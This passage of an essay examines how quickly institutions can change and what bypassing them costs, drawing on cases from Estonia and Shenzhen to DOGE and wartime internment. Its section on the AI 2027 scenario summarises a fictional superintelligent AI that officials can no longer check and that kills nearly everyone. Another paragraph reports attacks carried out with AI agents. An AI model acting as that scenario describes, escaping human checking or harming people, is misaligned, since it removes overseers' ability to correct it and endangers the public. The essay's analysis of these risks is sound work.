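Leaders who can override objections can also cause disasters. In 1958 China's leaders launched the Great Leap Forward, forcing peasants into communes and taking their grain based on invented production figures. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Looking only at fast changes that succeeded would make vetoes seem much less useful than they are.

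Estonia changed its institutions quickly with less coercion. In June 1992, ten months after regaining independence, it replaced the Soviet rouble with its own currency and fixed the exchange rate to the German mark. A three-person committee could make binding decisions about the reform. Inflation fell from over 1,000 percent in 1992 to about 90 percent in 1993. Most Estonians wanted a break with Moscow, so their leaders had unusually broad consent. But about a third of the population could not vote in the September 1992 parliamentary election. They were mostly Russian speakers who had moved there under Soviet rule and their descendants.

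| Case | Speed | What leaders suspended or supplied | Was knowledge scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, 1939 to 1944 | At least 45-fold in five years | Suspended profit limits and civilian production; supplied money and emergency authority | Partly, in design and production methods |
| East Asian growth | About 10 percent a year for decades | Supplied savings, education and strong governments; sometimes overrode owners | At home, but richer countries had it |
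| Estonia's currency | Ten months after independence | Supplied gold and foreign reserves; gave a small committee special powers | No, since other countries had used the same system |

East Asian countries grew more slowly as they caught up and had less to copy. AI could matter a great deal because it could give rich countries a supply of working designs well ahead of their own practice, which they have never had. They would still need the savings, workers and permission to use the designs.

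### Could new firms and countries make reform unnecessary?

Slow institutions might matter less if people could stop using them. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the "normal technology" view, describes how startups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI early and outcompete more cautious organisations. For example, a hospital that took two years to approve an AI system would lose its patients to one that took two weeks.

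Market competition can bring change quickly. A firm that starts with 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year will have more than half of it in six years. Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, and California created a legal category for such companies in 2013. In 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, chose to keep a rule requiring drivers to give fingerprints, so Uber left. The Texas legislature overrode the rule a year later and Uber returned. By then Uber had customers and drivers who wanted it back, and an untried technology doesn't have that support.

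Uber was an easy case because its drivers already owned cars and the roads were public. It still left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required taxi meters. A company that ignored drug regulations would have much more trouble, since hospitals and insurers would refuse to buy from it. *Lab vs. Life* also points out that customers' preferences and companies' fear of lawsuits slow adoption even where no regulator objects.

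Countries can compete by permitting more than others do, and a special zone lets a government try this in one place. China opened one in Shenzhen in 1980. In December 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a piece of land, although the constitution still prohibited such transfers. China amended the constitution four months later. This is one of the best examples of a zone changing the country around it, but China's leaders had created the zone and wanted the experiment.

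In Honduras, largely self-governing zones lost their legal basis after political support disappeared. A 2013 law had allowed the zones, and one of them, Próspera, let companies choose which regulations to follow and attracted firms offering experimental gene therapy. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022, and Próspera's developers responded that year with a claim for nearly $11 billion. In 2024 the supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional. The risk of such reversals gives investors good reason to worry about the next election when a factory needs 20 years to pay for itself.

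The larger a permissive country is, the more it could speed up the rest of the world. Suppose it grows at 30 percent a year while everyone else grows at 3 percent. If it starts with 1 percent of world output, it will have about 9 percent after ten years and half after about 20. If it starts with a quarter, as the United States roughly does, it will have half in under five years, and world growth will jump to nearly 10 percent at once. A small state could prove that something works, but it would take much longer than a large one to make the world richer by itself.

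Other countries can copy what works in a small state, though they often want to check it first. The FDA accepts evidence from foreign drug trials only if they meet certain standards, so a company that saved time by ignoring those standards might have to run its trial again. Strict rules in a large market can also change what companies sell elsewhere. The European Union required new phones to use a common charging socket from the end of 2024, and Apple changed its iPhones worldwide rather than make a separate European model.

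### What has no way around it?

Competition between jurisdictions helps only people who can go elsewhere. A water main for Hyderabad has to run under the city, where someone owns or uses each piece of land, and a foreign zone with excellent laws can't give the city permission to dig there.

Courts are also hard to avoid. Companies can agree to let a private arbitrator, or perhaps an AI, settle their disputes in a day, but only a state can seize the loser's property if it refuses to pay. People who never signed a contract, such as neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke, generally can't use private arbitration unless the factory agrees.

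The rich can leave the electricity grid more easily than the poor. Data centres can run gas turbines, and a household with a suitable roof can buy solar panels and batteries, but a tenant in a block of flats depends on the grid. If many of the best customers leave, the remaining customers have to share the cost of the same wires.

Leaving a slow institution can also make it worse. The economist Albert Hirschman noticed in the 1960s that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries had begun to compete with them. He argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, while the state covered the railways' losses. The same could happen to a slow public health service if everyone who could afford an AI clinic abroad used one. Competition forces firms to improve because they would otherwise go bankrupt, but governments rarely let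 a court or a water board go bankrupt.

### *AI 2027* and the pressure of a race

Military rivalry could be the strongest reason to go around institutions, because a government that fears defeat may override objections it would otherwise respect. The most detailed version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. It has a superhuman programmer by March 2027 and an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task by that December. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect shortages of resources such as computing power to slow the AI research. They also expect regulations and the time it takes to build factories to slow AI's effects on the economy. In the scenario,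 most of the research happens inside data centres, so the AI becomes superintelligent before it has to deal with the slower world outside.

In the scenario AI 2027, a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind OpenBrain, which makes American officials unwilling to stop. They plan, if necessary, to take other companies' data centres under an existing defence law and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. In one of the scenario's two endings, both countries create special economic zones in 2028 and waive most of the rules there. AI directs human workers through phones and glasses, and the zones are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. AI 2027 compares this with the conversion of American factories in the Second World War, but projects that it would go faster under superintelligent direction.

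Even here, some institutions stay slow. New medicines pass through the FDA faster than ever, but still at an "excruciatingly slow" pace. The zones succeed because governments supply land, money and permission, much as Roosevelt's government did. In that ending, the AI also kills nearly everyone in 2030, and AI 2027 does not recommend the choices that lead there.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed their dates several times. By January 2026 they expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his own median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving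 at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

That is an impressive record for such a specific forecast, but it mostly concerns software. The predictions about rivalry have been less accurate. The scenario had China bringing its AI projects together by mid-2026, which probably hasn't happened, according to the August update. The predictions about zones and robots are for 2028, so nobody can check them yet. The scenario's stated assumption is also that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates don't predict whether governments or voters will slow it down.

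Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that AI could learn so much before it leaves the laboratory. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they think researchers need feedback from people using each generation of AI before they can make the next one much better, so slow adoption also slows research. AI's recent gains in mathematics and programming are evidence against this in cases where a computer can check the answer. The objection is stronger for running a factory, where many problems appear only after production starts.

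*Engines of Power* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that electricity affected military strength broadly but after a long delay, and that it most helped countries that already had a strong industrial base. During the First World War, the American government restricted civilian electricity use in important industrial centres to supply war factories. A government that fears losing a war can redirect existing power stations and workers in weeks, but new power stations still take time to build.

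Rivals may also agree to slow down. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, Kokotajlo's team describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence until 2040. Even under this plan, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team's disagreement with Fukuyama about growth thus depends on whether AI and robots can do nearly all the work and whether governments let them, rather than on an arms race.

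### What happened when Washington tried to force the pace?

On 20 January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending and modernise the American government. DOGE was at first associated with Elon Musk, and its teams worked inside agencies, reviewing their contracts, grants and leases. Its temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026.

DOGE moved very fast. By April 2025 it had listed 65 percent of the contracts and 92 percent of the grants that it would eventually report as terminated. The civilian workforce also shrank quickly. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, a net fall of more than 11 percent. By January 2026 the federal workforce was the smallest in at least 15 years, according to the Partnership for Public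 Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*.

The savings are much less certain. DOGE claimed $215 billion in total, of which $110 billion came from contracts, grants and leases. Auditors examined that $110 billion in GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026):

- DOGE gave too little information to check how it had calculated 96 percent of the claimed savings on grants.
- Contracts that no agency had terminated accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings, although agencies may have reduced some of them in other ways.
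- DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer support at military clinics and hospitals. Officials had persuaded DOGE to leave the contract alone, so it saved nothing.
- In March 2025 DOGE listed 679 leases for termination. It later removed 415 of them, and 108 of the remaining 264 were already on their way out before DOGE existed.

Cancelling a contract is easier than eliminating the need for the work. DOGE, for example, claimed more than $28 million in savings from cutting a project to modernise financial management, which the Air Force had contracted out on behalf of another defence agency. Officials then extended the contract for six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract without competition to finish the work.

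Staff cuts probably saved more. Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, which favours smaller government, told The Center Square that they save about $41 billion a year, or just over 2 percent of the deficit. But the government also paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026). Most of that went to people who had agreed to resign later and stayed on the payroll until then. The savings could also disappear if having fewer tax officials meant collecting less tax. Americans fail to pay about $696 billion in tax on time each year, and a 6 percent rise in that amount would cancel all the savings Edwards estimates.

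Agencies reversed some of the cuts. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped its plan for mass layoffs after nearly 30,000 people left voluntarily. A research institute in the Department of Education had to rehire staff and restore contracts (Newhouse 2026, *Rehired researchers, restored contracts*). At the Energy Department, nearly a third of the 3,000 people who took the resignation offer had jobs the department considered "mission-critical" (Rogelberg 2026, *Elon Musk’s DOGE cost the Energy Department $235 million to pay workers*). But about 85 percent of the vacated posts were left unfilled, according to the government's personnel office (Newhouse 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*).

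DOGE also used AI, including a tool for finding unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool had read only the beginning of each document and sometimes got the contract's value wrong by millions of dollars. Current models would do this far better. If DOGE had asked one and waited for the answer, it could also have learned that the defence agency would still need to modernise its financial management.

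A president can cut staff and contracts quickly, but the government was still legally required to do much of the work those people had done. If DOGE aimed to shrink the government, it partly succeeded. The figures on savings and staff can't show whether it also made the government faster, because they don't measure how long people waited for permits or payments.

### Why harm can arrive first

Useful projects usually need many people to cooperate, but an attacker may not need anyone's consent. Jones concludes from his work on weak links that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one essential part can stop everything that depends on it. In the O-ring model, if ten tasks are each at 90 percent of full quality, perfecting one raises the value of the product by 11 percent, while destroying one reduces that value to zero.

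In autumn 2026, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, though not every breach necessarily involved AI.

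The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Many victims therefore knew enough to protect themselves but had not installed updates, replaced old systems or given anyone the job of doing so, much like the cities that stopped sending letters they knew worked. AI can do a lot of this work for defenders, but a hospital still has to let it change machines that patients depend on.

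Some harms would take longer. Jones also worries that someone could misuse AI to hack a virology laboratory, but making a biological weapon from scratch would require materials, equipment and practical skill, which take time to acquire. Backups also limit the damage. If an attack stops one payment network for a day, people can use another or pay in cash, so keeping alternatives available may protect a society better than making each system perfect.

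If AI's harms are visible while its largest benefits are still held up by trials or permits, that would also affect politics. Voters might demand new restrictions, including on uses of AI that had nothing to do with the harm. Or they might support emergency powers to install defences quickly, as Americans accepted rationing during the Second World War.

### What does going around people cost?

Governments can also use emergency powers to do harm. In 1942 the American government used wartime authority to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast and confine them in camps. Most were American citizens. The slower procedures that the government set aside existed partly to prevent this kind of abuse. Congress apologised and approved compensation in 1988, after many of those confined had died.

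The same government gave up many of its economic powers when the emergency ended, and the War Production Board closed in November 1945. Power that moves to an AI system or the company that runs it could be harder to take back, and the move doesn't require any change in the law. In *AI 2027*, officials still make the final decisions, but they nearly always accept the AI's advice and eventually can't check it.

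People also need records to judge whether a bypass worked. DOGE did not answer the GAO's questions about its savings, and by the end of March 2025 it had removed the details that identified contracts at the foreign aid agency. The auditors could check many of those contracts only because they had downloaded the list earlier.

Losing experienced staff makes a mistake harder to undo. The GAO found that departures from the government's personnel office had reduced its "institutional knowledge and operational capacity", HR Dive reports. A city that let a company's AI run its permit office could face the same problem after a few years, if the officials who knew how to run the office had left and the company held the records. The city could reduce this risk by keeping copies of the records, continuing to train some staff, and ending the arrangement on a set date unless the council renews it. These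 steps would cost money and take time, and a council in a race with its neighbours would be tempted to skip them.
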